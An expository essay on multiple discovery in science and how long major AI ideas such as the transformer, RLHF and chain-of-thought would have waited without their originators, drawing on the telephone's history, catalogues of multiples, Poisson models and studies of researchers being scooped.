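# How long major AI ideas would have waited without their originators, and what multiple discovery implies

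## What a counterfactual lag is and why it cannot be observed directly

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently arrive at the same idea. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out evolution by natural selection. Sociologists of science call such a discovery a multiple, and a discovery with only one known discoverer a singleton. Many readers of the long lists of multiples conclude that a discoverer mattered little if someone else was about to find the same thing. *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a question thread on the forum LessWrong, starts from that inference and asks for discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

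In 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design used in most of today's large language models. If they had spent that year on something else, how much later would the rest of the field have had the transformer, or something as good? Replaceability is the claim that someone else would have done nearly the same thing, so the originators' own contribution was small. A delay of a few months would give that claim some support, but much less than that if the delay were five years. The same question applies to three other ideas behind current AI systems: reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain-of-thought prompting and tool-using agents.

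### The lags, with the telephone as the example

An idea's counterfactual lag is how much later it would have appeared if its originator, the person or group credited with first publishing or demonstrating it, had not produced it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this lag to explain the value of research. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (Haggstrom, 2014), he treats a discovery as moving the arrival of information from a later time to an earlier one. The discovery is then worth only as much as having the information earlier, which may be much less than the information itself is worth.

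"The idea" in that definition can mean two things, as the history of the telephone shows. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech over a wire. Hounshell (1980), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, reconstructed how both came to be there. Alexander Graham Bell, a 29-year-old amateur inventor, filed a patent application. Hours later Elisha Gray, a professional who had been patenting electrical inventions for almost a decade, filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in development. Both men described a transmitter in which the voice shakes a diaphragm, the diaphragm moves a wire in a liquid, and the changing electrical resistance makes the current vary with the sound.

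The observed gap is the time in the actual record between the first discoverer and the next. For Bell and Gray it was a few hours, but that depends on which event counts as the discovery. Gray sketched his liquid transmitter on 11 February and Bell sketched his on 9 March, so Gray was almost four weeks ahead by that measure.

The design lag is the counterfactual lag until someone publishes essentially the same method. Without Bell, the design lag for the liquid transmitter is close to zero, at least on paper, because Gray's caveat would still have reached the Patent Office that day. The function lag is the counterfactual lag until some method, perhaps a different one, does the same job about as well. The two lags differ here because the first commercial telephones, in 1877, were not much more than improved versions of a magnet-and-diaphragm instrument that Bell had built in 1875. The magnet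 instrument was a substitute, a different method that could serve the same purpose. If nobody had thought of the liquid transmitter, customers might have had telephones at about the same date. However, Hounshell notes that Bell returned to the magnet design only after the variable-resistance instrument had carried speech, so the substitute may owe something to the method it displaced.

A third interval, the uptake lag, runs from an idea's first discovery to its wide use. In 1861 Johann Reis, a German schoolmaster, built a laboratory device to reproduce music and the voice, and coined the word "telephone" for it. In 1874 the leading journal of the telegraph industry still dismissed it as a scientific curiosity, and one of Gray's patent attorneys thought it was a toy. Counting from Reis, the uptake lag was at least sixteen years. Unlike the design and function lags, which belong to a history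 that did not happen, the uptake lag is part of actual history, so historians can measure it once they agree on what counts as first discovery and wide use.

Bell and Gray also framed the telephone differently. An idea's framing is the purpose and description under which it is first presented, and it affects who uses the idea and how. Both men came to speech through the multiplex telegraph, a scheme for sending many messages down one wire, which telegraph companies would have paid a lot for. In October 1875 Gray wrote to his attorney that a talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". When the two filings collided he could still have contested Bell's patent, but his attorney and his financial backer advised against it, and he dropped the matter. Bell, who taught the deaf and knew the physiology of speech, believed from early on that a working telephone would be a very important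 invention. The gap of a few hours between the filings is therefore good evidence that a description of the device would have existed without Bell, but poor evidence about when anyone would have had a telephone.

### Why the observed gap misleads

Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research on the subject, that once a discovery is published, the people capable of making it independently are likely to learn of it and move on to other work. The history of discovery is therefore censored in the statistical sense, meaning that observation stops before the event of interest, here an independent discovery, has happened.

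In an invented example, an originator has a working method in January and publishes it in April. Working independently, one rival team would finish in March, a second in November, and a third two years later. The March team appears in the histories as a co-discoverer with a gap of two months. The other two read the April paper and stop, and nobody learns that they were working on the idea. Without the March team, the idea would appear in the histories as a singleton, although the true design lag would be ten months. Censoring therefore makes many ideas that had rivals close behind look like the work of one irreplaceable group. It also means that the multiples in the catalogues mostly have short gaps, because a rival had to finish before the news arrived.

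Counterfactual lag is harder to observe when results spread quickly, and in machine learning they spread very quickly because researchers post preprints (papers put online before peer review) as soon as they are ready. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) studied papers at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, using a method that other researchers had used to find simultaneous discoveries in physics. It found that they were an order of magnitude rarer in AI, with one confirmed pair on the same topic. Preprints may explain this by turning what would have been parallel discoveries into chains of papers that cite one another. If so, the scarcity of multiples in AI is weak evidence that AI ideas had only one possible source. A method tuned to physics may also miss some pairs.

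Clancy also reports a patent study that measured how much disclosure matters. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, which could take years, but it later began disclosing them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues (2020) compared applicants on either side of the change and found that earlier disclosure cut the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. The effect is modest, but the study compares early disclosure with late disclosure rather than with none, and inventors probably search patent files less eagerly than AI researchers read new papers.

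Publishing an idea teaches it to rivals as well as stopping them from finding it independently. *Transformer* (2017), Google's announcement of the design, pointed readers to a newly released software library that let anyone train a transformer in a few commands. A researcher who had been working towards a similar design that summer had good reason to download the library. When a burst of similar work follows a paper within months, the field may have been close to the idea already, or researchers may have learned it from the paper.

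It is also often doubtful that a second discoverer worked independently, and wrongly assuming so makes lags look shorter than they were. Bell learned of Gray's work on audio-frequency currents in the spring of 1874 and at once sped up his own, and by 1875 each man suspected the other of spying. Hounshell notes that historians still dispute how and when the paragraph on variable resistance got into Bell's patent specification. The Science Museum's *Bell's Heart On The Line* also raises the suspicion that Bell made illicit additions to his papers. If Bell took the idea from Gray, their famous case is not a multiple discovery. Computer counts can also mistake one group's work for independent discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used citation patterns to pick out likely simultaneous discoveries, then checked 80 prominent papers by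 hand. Of these, 64 were simultaneous discoveries of some kind, but only 34 acknowledged an independent counterpart. The other 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications.

People find some ideas and then ignore them, as in the case of Reis. *Re-inventing Willis* gives another example, the branching process, a mathematical model of how a line of descendants grows or dies out. Bienaymé and Cournot had it in 1845–47, Galton and Watson found it again in 1873–75, Fisher again in 1922, and several others later. Neglect helps the historian by removing the censoring, because the later researchers didn't know of the earlier discovery. As a commenter in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* said, a singleton is hard to verify unless the discovery was neglected for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were. But a long gap before rediscovery doesn't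 mean that the first discoverer brought the idea forward by that much. Other scientists rediscovered Mendel's laws decades later, and biology might have had them at about the same date without him.

Even with a perfect historical record, a counterfactual lag would depend on whom we imagine removing. Haggstrom gives the case of Parisi's conjecture, a problem in mathematics. Two groups using different approaches announced on the same day that they had solved it. Removing one group would not have delayed the proof, so each group's lag is zero. Removing both might have delayed it by years; Haggstrom supposes ten for the sake of argument but calls the figure pure speculation. An originator can therefore have a short lag even when the small community they belonged to has a long one.

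### Language models and the four ideas

The case histories use a few technical terms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its output is, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on examples chosen for a particular purpose. A prompt is the text that a user gives a finished model to continue. Prompting does not change the model's numbers.

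The transformer is a neural network design. According to leerob's developer glossary, *Transformers*, the strongest language models before 2017 read text one piece at a time and carried a running memory forward. These recurrent networks trained slowly and lost information from earlier in long passages. A transformer reads every position at once, so many processors can share the work of training. It uses an operation called attention, which lets any piece of the text draw directly on any other.

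Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. A tool-using agent is a language model in a loop with other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses its next action.

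The distinction between design and function applies to the transformer as it does to the telephone. At a conference session that NVIDIA reported on, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. The industrial revolution could have run on steam, he said, "but it would just have been a pain". If he is right, the transformer's function lag could be short even if its design lag was long. How short depends on how much extra cost and trouble a substitute can involve and still count as working "about as well".

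### What each kind of evidence could show

The oldest evidence comes from catalogues of multiples and the chance models that later researchers fitted to them. The sociologist Robert Merton even argued that multiples are the common pattern in science and singletons the exception. Catalogues prove that independent discovery happens, but Clancy points out that they cannot show how often, because their compilers do not survey the whole population of ideas. The results also depend on what the compilers count as "the same" discovery. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, look for functional equivalence by grouping papers that independently displace the same earlier work in later citations, and they conclude that breakthroughs typically come as multiples. Their measure is closer to function than to design, but citations record whom later researchers chose to credit, not whether two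 methods work equally well.

Surveys and censuses of scooped research estimate the share of projects on which a second team was working on the same problem. Under some assumptions, that share can be converted into a waiting time, but only for an average project. The discovery rate is the chance per year that someone other than the originator makes a given discovery. It is probably much higher for ideas whose importance people can see in advance, because more people look for them. Clancy expects the long waits to be among ideas that look important only afterwards. Which group an AI idea belongs to depends on whether people could see its importance before it was published.

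Dated records of the four ideas show which ingredients were available, who was working on what, and how soon others published. If a second discovery was independent, its date sets an upper limit on the design lag, because the rival would have published by then even without the originator. If the originator's publication stopped the rivals, there is no such limit, and the historian has to estimate the lag from how close they seem to have been to the idea.

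Natural experiments come closest to showing how a field would have progressed without an idea's originator. War or secrecy has sometimes cut one group of researchers off from another's results, and leading scientists have died in mid-career. In both cases other researchers continue without the missing results or person, which partly reveals how long an idea would have waited. Most of these cases come from fields far from machine learning, so applying their lags to AI requires an argument about how similar the fields are.

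Controlled comparisons provide evidence only about the function lag. Experimenters replace an idea in a system with a substitute and measure how much performance drops. At best, this shows that another method could have done the job. It does not show when anyone would have built that method, and people who build the substitute today already know what they are trying to match.

The last kind of evidence is the estimates of participants and close observers, who often know about rivals that never published. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread relaying James Watson's account, Watson and Francis Crick thought their competitors for the structure of DNA were months behind, perhaps a year. Albert Einstein judged in retrospect that special relativity had been "ripe for discovery in 1905". Hindsight biases such judgements towards short lags. Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers*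 sketches an imaginary route from simple word-counting models to the transformer, in which each step naturally fixes a problem with the one before, so the result seems obvious. Gwern writes that the real design came out of a huge amount of trial and error, and the step that leads to attention is hard to motivate even for someone who knows the destination. Experts can also make the opposite mistake. In June 1876 Gray watched Bell demonstrate the telephone in Philadelphia and told an associate that its commercial value would be limited.

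## Catalogues of multiple discovery and the chance models fitted to them

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an article listing some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, credits the list with firmly establishing among sociologists the idea that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. He adds that this idea is itself a multiple discovery, since Thomas Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, among many others, had all remarked on independent discovery and drawn much the same conclusion.

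Later catalogues were much larger. Merton worked from 264 cases dated between 1600 and 1950. The psychologist Dean Simonton gathered 1,434 from the years 1350 to 1990, which according to Li and colleagues took a decade of manual searching. All these compilers searched the historical record for cases in which more than one person seemed to have had the same idea, so a longer list mainly reflects more searching.

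### Merton's claim about singletons

Merton (1961) went well beyond the list in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an online essay on his work, quotes him as calling all scientific discoveries "in principle multiples" and singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". On this view, a singleton is usually a discovery that others would have made if someone had not published it first.

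Merton had evidence that this happens. The physicist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and after his death other people made them again without knowing of his work. Scientists also behave as if rivals were close, keeping early results secret, rushing into print and quarrelling over priority. One aim of the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, an American clearing house in Merton's day, was to spare researchers the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that someone else had done the work.

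Almost any evidence can be made to fit the claim. If two people make a discovery, it is a multiple, and if only one does, the others are said to have been forestalled. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". The words "in principle" make it even harder to refute because they set no time limit, so a discovery that would have waited two centuries for its next discoverer is still a potential multiple.

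Merton's claim can be tested when it concerns rivals who existed. Forestalled researchers leave drafts, notebooks and abandoned projects, and they can be surveyed about what happened. Unpublished discoveries like Cavendish's provide a second test, because a result that nobody had read could not have forestalled anyone. Either test can go against Merton in a particular case, but neither can refute the general claim.

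Merton was also more careful in 1963 about what multiples imply than many people who cite him. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which researchers had so far identified poorly. Historians usually know who made a discovery, but they rarely know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem, and for how long, before a solution becomes likely. He concluded from this that a funding agency that cuts "wasteful duplication" by backing a single team on each problem may make a nearly certain discovery uncertain.

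Merton also rejected the argument that all but one of the discoverers in a multiple were superfluous. He called it "logically air-tight and sociologically false", because it assumes that a discovery enters science as soon as someone makes it. Scientists overlook many published results, and a second or third announcement improves the odds that anyone takes notice. He also thought that other people would eventually have found what a great scientist found, but that it would have taken many of them, each finding a part. If so, without the great scientist the parts would have been found separately, and the last might have taken a long time.

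### What the Poisson model implies

Chance alone might also produce multiples. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price took up this idea in the 1960s, and Simonton developed it. Price pictured blindfolded people reaching into an apple tree. Suppose there are a thousand apples and a thousand pickers, and each picker grabs one apple at random. About 368 apples will have no hand on them, about 368 will have one hand, and about 264 will have two or more. (Merton's list also has 264 entries, which is a coincidence.)

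The apples are ideas and the pickers are researchers. When many people each have a small, independent chance of finding a given idea, the number who find it follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. If ideas have *m* discoverers on average, the chance that exactly *k* people find a particular one is

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With *m* = 1, this gives a 37 per cent chance of no discoverer, a 37 per cent chance of one, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more.

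A catalogue of multiples omits ideas found by one person or by nobody, so a modeller has to estimate *m* from the multiples alone. Under the formula, ideas with three discoverers are *m*/3 times as common as ideas with two, so a list with about three pairs for every triple suggests an *m* near one. The formula then gives the two figures of 37 per cent. Nobody has counted the undiscovered ideas, so the figure for them depends on the assumption that the formula holds where there are no data.

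The table shows how the shares change with *m*.

| Average discoverers per idea | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Singletons as a share of ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 77% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 31% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |

In the row for *m* = 1, a large field would produce thousands of multiples, enough to fill any catalogue. Yet more than a third of discoverable ideas go unfound, and 58 per cent of those that are found have only one discoverer, without whom, within the model, nobody would find them. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with most discoveries having depended on the person who made them. Discovery becomes nearly inevitable only at a higher average. At *m* = 3, only 5 per cent of ideas go unfound, but multiples should then outnumber singletons by more than five to one, and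 catalogues can't show that they do because they leave out singletons.

The model is of limited use for estimating lags because it has no time variable. "Never found" means only "not found in the period that the count covers". If the same people searched for twice as long, *m* would rise from 1 to 2 and the share of unfound ideas would fall from 37 to 14 per cent. The model is therefore compatible both with the view that every discovery is inevitable in the end and with the view that many discoveries would have waited decades.

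The model also leaves out forestalling. Price's blindfolded picker reaches for an apple whether or not somebody else is already holding it, but a researcher who reads that a rival has finished usually stops. Real catalogues therefore contain fewer multiples than blind picking would produce, and an *m* fitted to them is too low for estimating what would have happened without the originator. This supports Merton's argument. The size of the error depends on how many researchers were beaten to a result without any historian recording it, which surveys of scooped scientists are meant to measure.

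### A long tail in place of the Poisson curve

Li and colleagues tested the Poisson shape on a much larger body of material. They based their automatic method for recognising two papers as the same breakthrough on the disruption index, a citation score between −1 and 1. The score is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, minus the number that cite both, divided by the number that cite the paper, its references or both. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on.

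They argue that a paper with a high score has displaced its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They count papers that displace the same reference as one multiple discovery. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the double helix displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken triple helix, which Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently rejected in the same year.

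Li and colleagues took journal articles published between 1900 and 2020, kept the 12,564 with at least 100 citations and a disruption score above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. They then looked at how many discoverers each multiple discovery had in this set and three others: Merton's list, Simonton's list, and 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, where two structures count as the same discovery if their computed similarity is above 50 per cent.

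All four distributions had long tails, with many more ideas that had many discoverers than the Poisson formula predicts. For a list of Merton's size and an average of one discoverer per idea, the formula predicts about 184 pairs, 61 triples, 15 quadruples and 3 quintuples, and probably no more than one idea with more than five discoverers. Li and colleagues accept that the long tails undermine the mathematical side of Merton's theory, but say they still support his main claim that scientific discoveries are inevitable.

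That last step does not follow. We would expect a long tail if some ideas attract far more searchers than others, and in that case the typical idea is less certain to be found. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of ideas draw 5.5 discoverers on average and the rest draw 0.5. The overall average is still one, but the share of ideas that nobody finds rises from 37 to about 55 per cent, because the extra discoverers go to ideas that someone would have found anyway. Li and colleagues' data also begin with papers that succeeded, so they contain nothing about ideas that stayed unfound. In their closing sentences, Li and colleagues grant that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, but their method does not measure the "when", which is the counterfactual lag.

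Their evidence that the index picks out papers doing the same job is also fairly weak. They report that a high-scoring paper shares a field label with its most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent for random pairs. But the labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", and 38 per cent of the papers still share no label with the work they are supposed to have replaced. Two papers that displace the same reference may also have been published decades apart, by people who knew of each other, so the grouping alone does not establish that they worked independently.

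The transformer shows how badly the method fits AI. Li and colleagues list the ten breakthrough papers that scientists nominated most often in a survey, and *Attention Is All You Need* is among them. They pair it with a 1997 paper on long short-term memory, the leading kind of recurrent network, and give the transformer paper a disruption score of 0.03, far below the 0.2 they require of a breakthrough. They also leave conference papers out of their main dataset, on the grounds that people cite them differently, but the transformer paper appeared at a conference, as does much important work in machine learning.

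The score is low because the index rates a paper highly only if it draws many citations compared with its most famous reference and the papers citing it do not also cite that reference. The 1997 paper is extremely well known, and researchers writing about transformers often cite it alongside the transformer paper. Yet the transformer did displace recurrent networks in language modelling, in the ordinary sense of the word. Because the index misses one of the clearest displacements in the field, it cannot settle whether AI breakthroughs come as multiples.

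### Finding twins in the citation record

The disruption index has another flaw, which matters more for counting multiples than for most of its other uses. When two teams make a discovery at about the same time, they often cite each other. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* shows how this distorts the index. Anyone who later cites both papers is citing a paper and one of its own references, so the index treats them as still relying on older work. In the extreme case, a single citation can move a paper's score from 1 to −1.

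Two teams announced the J/ψ meson, a new subatomic particle, on the same day in November 1974, and their papers appeared in the same journal issue. The papers score −0.11 and −0.64, but would score 0.085 and 0.80 without the citations between them. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass drops from 0.28 to −0.27 because it cites François Englert and Robert Brout, who had published the same mechanism shortly before. A rule that keeps only scores above 0.2 discards all three papers. Li and colleagues' sample is therefore probably missing many of the clearest multiples, those in which the discoverers acknowledged each other.

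*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* replaces the index with an embedding, which places similar items close together in an abstract space. Each paper gets two positions, one learned from the work it draws on and the other from the work that draws on it. The distance between them measures how disruptive the paper is. Two papers whose second positions nearly coincide have influenced later research in much the same way, so they are candidates for being the same discovery.

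The researchers applied this to about 330,000 articles in the journals of the American Physical Society. They found 18,417 pairs of papers from the same year that were each other's closest neighbours, and checked by hand only the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. They judged 64 of these to be simultaneous discoveries, 34 of them independent.

This is a better way to find multiples, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. The method had already singled out the 80 papers as near-twins, so 34 in 80 measures the method's accuracy. The same-year rule leaves out pairs published much more than a year apart. The test of independence was whether a paper mentioned its counterpart, so it most likely misses authors who did not know of each other or chose not to mention the other paper. All the papers are in physics, where researchers have long shared a small number of journals, unlike in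 AI.

### What goes into a count

Each of these counts starts from ideas that worked and that people later thought worth recording. Merton complained that the failures were missing, and larger datasets have the same flaw. If ten groups failed to solve a problem over thirty years, a catalogue would not record their failures, although they would be strong evidence that the eventual solver was hard to replace.

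Compilers must also decide which discoveries count as the same. Ball (2016) points out that several other people in the early twentieth century imagined something like Alfred Wegener's 1912 theory of continental drift, though it looks like a singleton because geologists did not accept it until the 1960s. Some lists name ten earlier proposers, beginning with the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius in 1596. A Poisson model with an average of one would produce an idea with eleven discoverers about once in a hundred million ideas. Part of the long tail may therefore come from compilers who counted a passing remark about the fit of two coastlines as the same discovery as a worked-out theory.

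The historian Thomas Kuhn had a similar objection to a standard example, the conservation of energy, which lists of multiple discoveries credit to several people working in the 1840s. In a passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn denied that they had simultaneously discovered the same thing. He argued that they had found different pieces, quickly and in no particular order, and that later physicists assembled the theory from them. Each piece looks like the whole theory to someone who reads it with the finished version in mind.

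Near-misses can also change status years later. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. Peter Neumann later showed that most of it was already in a book Camille Jordan published in 1870. If that is enough to count Jordan as a discoverer, the theorem has three discoverers rather than two, and the gap between the first and last discovery is 109 years rather than zero.

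Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a theorem states exactly what its discoverer found. Whitty collects many multiples there. Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland and Takakazu Seki in Japan both described what we now call the Bernoulli numbers, in books published posthumously in 1713 and 1712 respectively. Whitty also describes a case that fits Merton's view badly. In the late 1970s several mathematicians independently guessed that any map-like network of a certain kind must contain a triangle, and Whitty thinks that anyone at the front of the subject might have done so. A doctoral student, supervised by a leading expert in the difficult methods the proof needed, proved it in 1998. Whitty judges that the chance of anyone else proving it that year was very remote. Only the guess was a multiple, because many people could see the question but very few had the means to answer it.

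### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

In April 2024 John Wentworth posted the question thread *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, asking for the opposite of Merton's catalogue. He offered four examples, which he called tentative. Claude Shannon's information theory came 20 years after the nearest earlier work, and nobody had got much closer in between. Wentworth recalled that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics of special relativity 20 years before Einstein but didn't understand what it meant. Someone noticed the antibiotic effect of mould 30 years before penicillin, but nobody pursued it as a medicine. Louis Pasteur put together the germ theory of disease two centuries after the microscope made it possible.

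These examples also depend on what counts as the same discovery, but Wentworth defines it more narrowly. A compiler of multiples would count Lorentz and Poincaré as co-discoverers of relativity, while Wentworth treats their equations as a near-miss and Einstein's interpretation as the discovery. Both choices are defensible, but they give different answers about whether relativity was a multiple. The gap Wentworth gives for relativity is also too long, because Einstein named Lorentz's 1895 work as the part he had known. A long quiet period before a discovery does not show that the wait would have been long without its originator. Shannon's work came twenty years after the nearest earlier work, but the tools and the interest may have arrived only at the end of that period.

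A reply in the thread makes this objection and suggests two kinds of better evidence. The first is testimony from everyone in a small research community that they were nowhere near the result, although colleagues may be gracious, and may not know what their own students were about to find. Stronger evidence would be a discovery that its author lost and that experts recognised as a major advance when it turned up decades later. For example, Pierre de Fermat's own proof of his last theorem would have qualified if it had been found in an attic in 1950.

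The nearest real case is that of Gregor Mendel, who published his laws of heredity in 1866. Hardly anyone took them up. In 1900, 34 years later, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each published similar results. Because so few people had read Mendel's paper, it kept almost no one else from making the discovery.

Over those years Mendel was as far ahead of his contemporaries as anyone on Wentworth's list. If the 1900 papers were independent of Mendel's, the design lag for his laws was about 34 years, but historians still argue over whether de Vries had seen Mendel's paper before he finished his own. If he had, the true lag could be longer.

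The burst in 1900 is also evidence against a constant chance of discovery. Three discoveries scattered at random over 35 years would all land in the same year about once in 1,200 trials. The chance was probably very low in the 1860s and much higher by 1900, after biologists had seen chromosomes divide and had begun their own breeding experiments. So the discovery rate when an originator publishes can be a poor guide to the rate ten or twenty years later, and a lag that looks very long at first may end suddenly when the rest of the field catches up.

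Merton counts Mendel's laws as a multiple, and he is right that other people would have found them. Wentworth could reply that nobody came near them for a generation. But biologists did not take up Mendel's work during those 34 years, so biology gained very little from having the laws early.

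## How often researchers are scooped, and what that says about waiting times

Measuring how often a second discoverer is close behind requires starting from a whole population of projects, which the catalogues don't do, and counting the ones that had a rival. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with a survey of scientists, an archive of protein structures, the vocabulary of a small field, a database of medical papers and US patent records. Clancy concludes from these studies that simultaneous discovery is fairly rare, occurring in about 2 to 3 per cent of academic projects and a far smaller share of patents.

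We can't convert that share into a waiting time without knowing how long each project was exposed to rivals. A 3 per cent chance of a rival in three months implies a much shorter wait than a 3 per cent chance in a year. The studies cover very different lengths of time, which changes what some of their headline figures mean.

### What scientists reported

A scientist is scooped when someone else publishes the same result first. In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American academics how often this had happened to them, and he published the answers in *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy, the survey reached 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63 per cent said they had been scooped at least once in their careers, and 16 per cent more than once.

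Hagstrom also asked how concerned they were about being scooped on their current research, and 1.2 per cent replied that they already had been. Clancy assumes that people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, which makes the risk over a whole project about 2.5 per cent. This figure rests on only about two dozen people (1.2 per cent of 1,947).

The career figure gives a rough check on the per-project rate. At 2.5 per cent a project, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63 per cent chance of being scooped at least once, which is a lot for a sample that included young researchers. If the typical respondent had finished 20 projects, the risk would be nearer 5 per cent each. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery, and a disappointed scientist may overestimate how similar a rival's paper is to their own.

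### A near-census of protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, relied on records from the Protein Data Bank rather than on memory. Structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional protein shapes they have worked out, usually by X-ray, in this archive. Journals require the deposit before they publish. The archive keeps it secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper does. A second team that deposits the same protein during those months has almost certainly worked without seeing the first team's result. Its deposit stays on record even if the team then gives up.

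In one race in the data, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data on a protein complex in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, did. Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013 and Leiden on 3 April. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. The two structures were nearly identical, so without the Irvine team the design lag would have been about two months at most.

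Hill and Stein treat two proteins as the same if at least half of their amino-acid sequence matches. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 structures, or about 5 per cent. The chance that a rival scooped a project between its deposit and its release was 2.9 per cent. Clancy, working from an earlier version of the study, compares this figure with Hagstrom's 2.5 per cent, but Hagstrom's figure covers a whole project, while the 2.9 per cent covers only the last few months.

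The 2.9 per cent average also includes many structures that nobody could have scooped, because an earlier team had already published the same protein or a close relative. A companion paper, Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), keeps only the first structure of each kind. Of the 20,434 that remain, about 7 per cent were in a race with another team that had finished before the winner's result became public. This figure is more useful for estimating counterfactual lags, since it concerns originators and the rivals just behind them.

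The 7 per cent figure leaves out teams that were slightly further behind. Where the dates allowed a comparison, Hill and Stein counted 979 scooped teams that had already deposited and 1,778 that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited. The second count includes only teams that eventually deposited, so the true number of rivals that had collected data was higher.

Only 33 per cent of the scooped papers in Hill and Stein's study cite the winner, and the share was under 14 per cent when the two releases were less than a month apart. A method that identifies independent discoveries by whether the authors mention each other, as the study of American Physical Society papers did, will miss most of them. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of a scoop between submission and publication at 27 per cent, while the rate in the archive was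 8 per cent for comparable high-profile projects. Scientists in this field believed that rivals were much closer than they were, although only 9 per cent of those invited replied, and those who worry most may have been keener to answer.

### Keywords, paired citations and patents

Other populations are harder to define. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. A new word in that field usually means that someone has borrowed a concept from another field. Clancy reports that 3,488 new words appeared again in a later year, and that 197 of them (5.6 per cent) had been introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy suggests that 2 to 3 per cent is more accurate. Painter and colleagues found that the co-authors of such papers were no more geographically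 concentrated than those of comparable papers, which they take as a sign that new ideas come from a shared pool of knowledge rather than from local circles.

Michaël Bikard identifies simultaneous discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite side by side in the same brackets. The two papers in such a pair probably report the same discovery. Bikard (2013), *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, used this method to identify 578 simultaneous discoveries. A later version found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers.

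Dividing one number by the other gives a tiny share, but most PubMed papers could not have qualified. Clancy notes that each paper needed at least five citations, and that at least three papers citing both had to be available in full text. Nobody has counted the papers that meet these conditions. If one in ten PubMed papers does, up to 0.7 per cent of those that qualify have a twin, and if one in a hundred does, up to 7 per cent. The method finds only discoveries for which, as Bikard puts it in INSEAD Knowledge, the two papers share credit, so it also misses races in which the winner took nearly all the citations.

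The pairs are more useful for studying whether it matters who makes a discovery that someone else is making too. Bikard compared 39 discoveries that a university and a company had each made at about the same time, and his results indicate that the company's version had more effect on later technology. If that holds more widely, a short design lag doesn't guarantee that an idea would have had the same consequences if someone else had come up with it.

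Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two groups applied for substantively the same invention, the patent office opened an interference, a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. Clancy reports that Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) assembled all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Even if every decision concerned a genuine double invention, they would amount to 0.02 per cent of the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the matching years.

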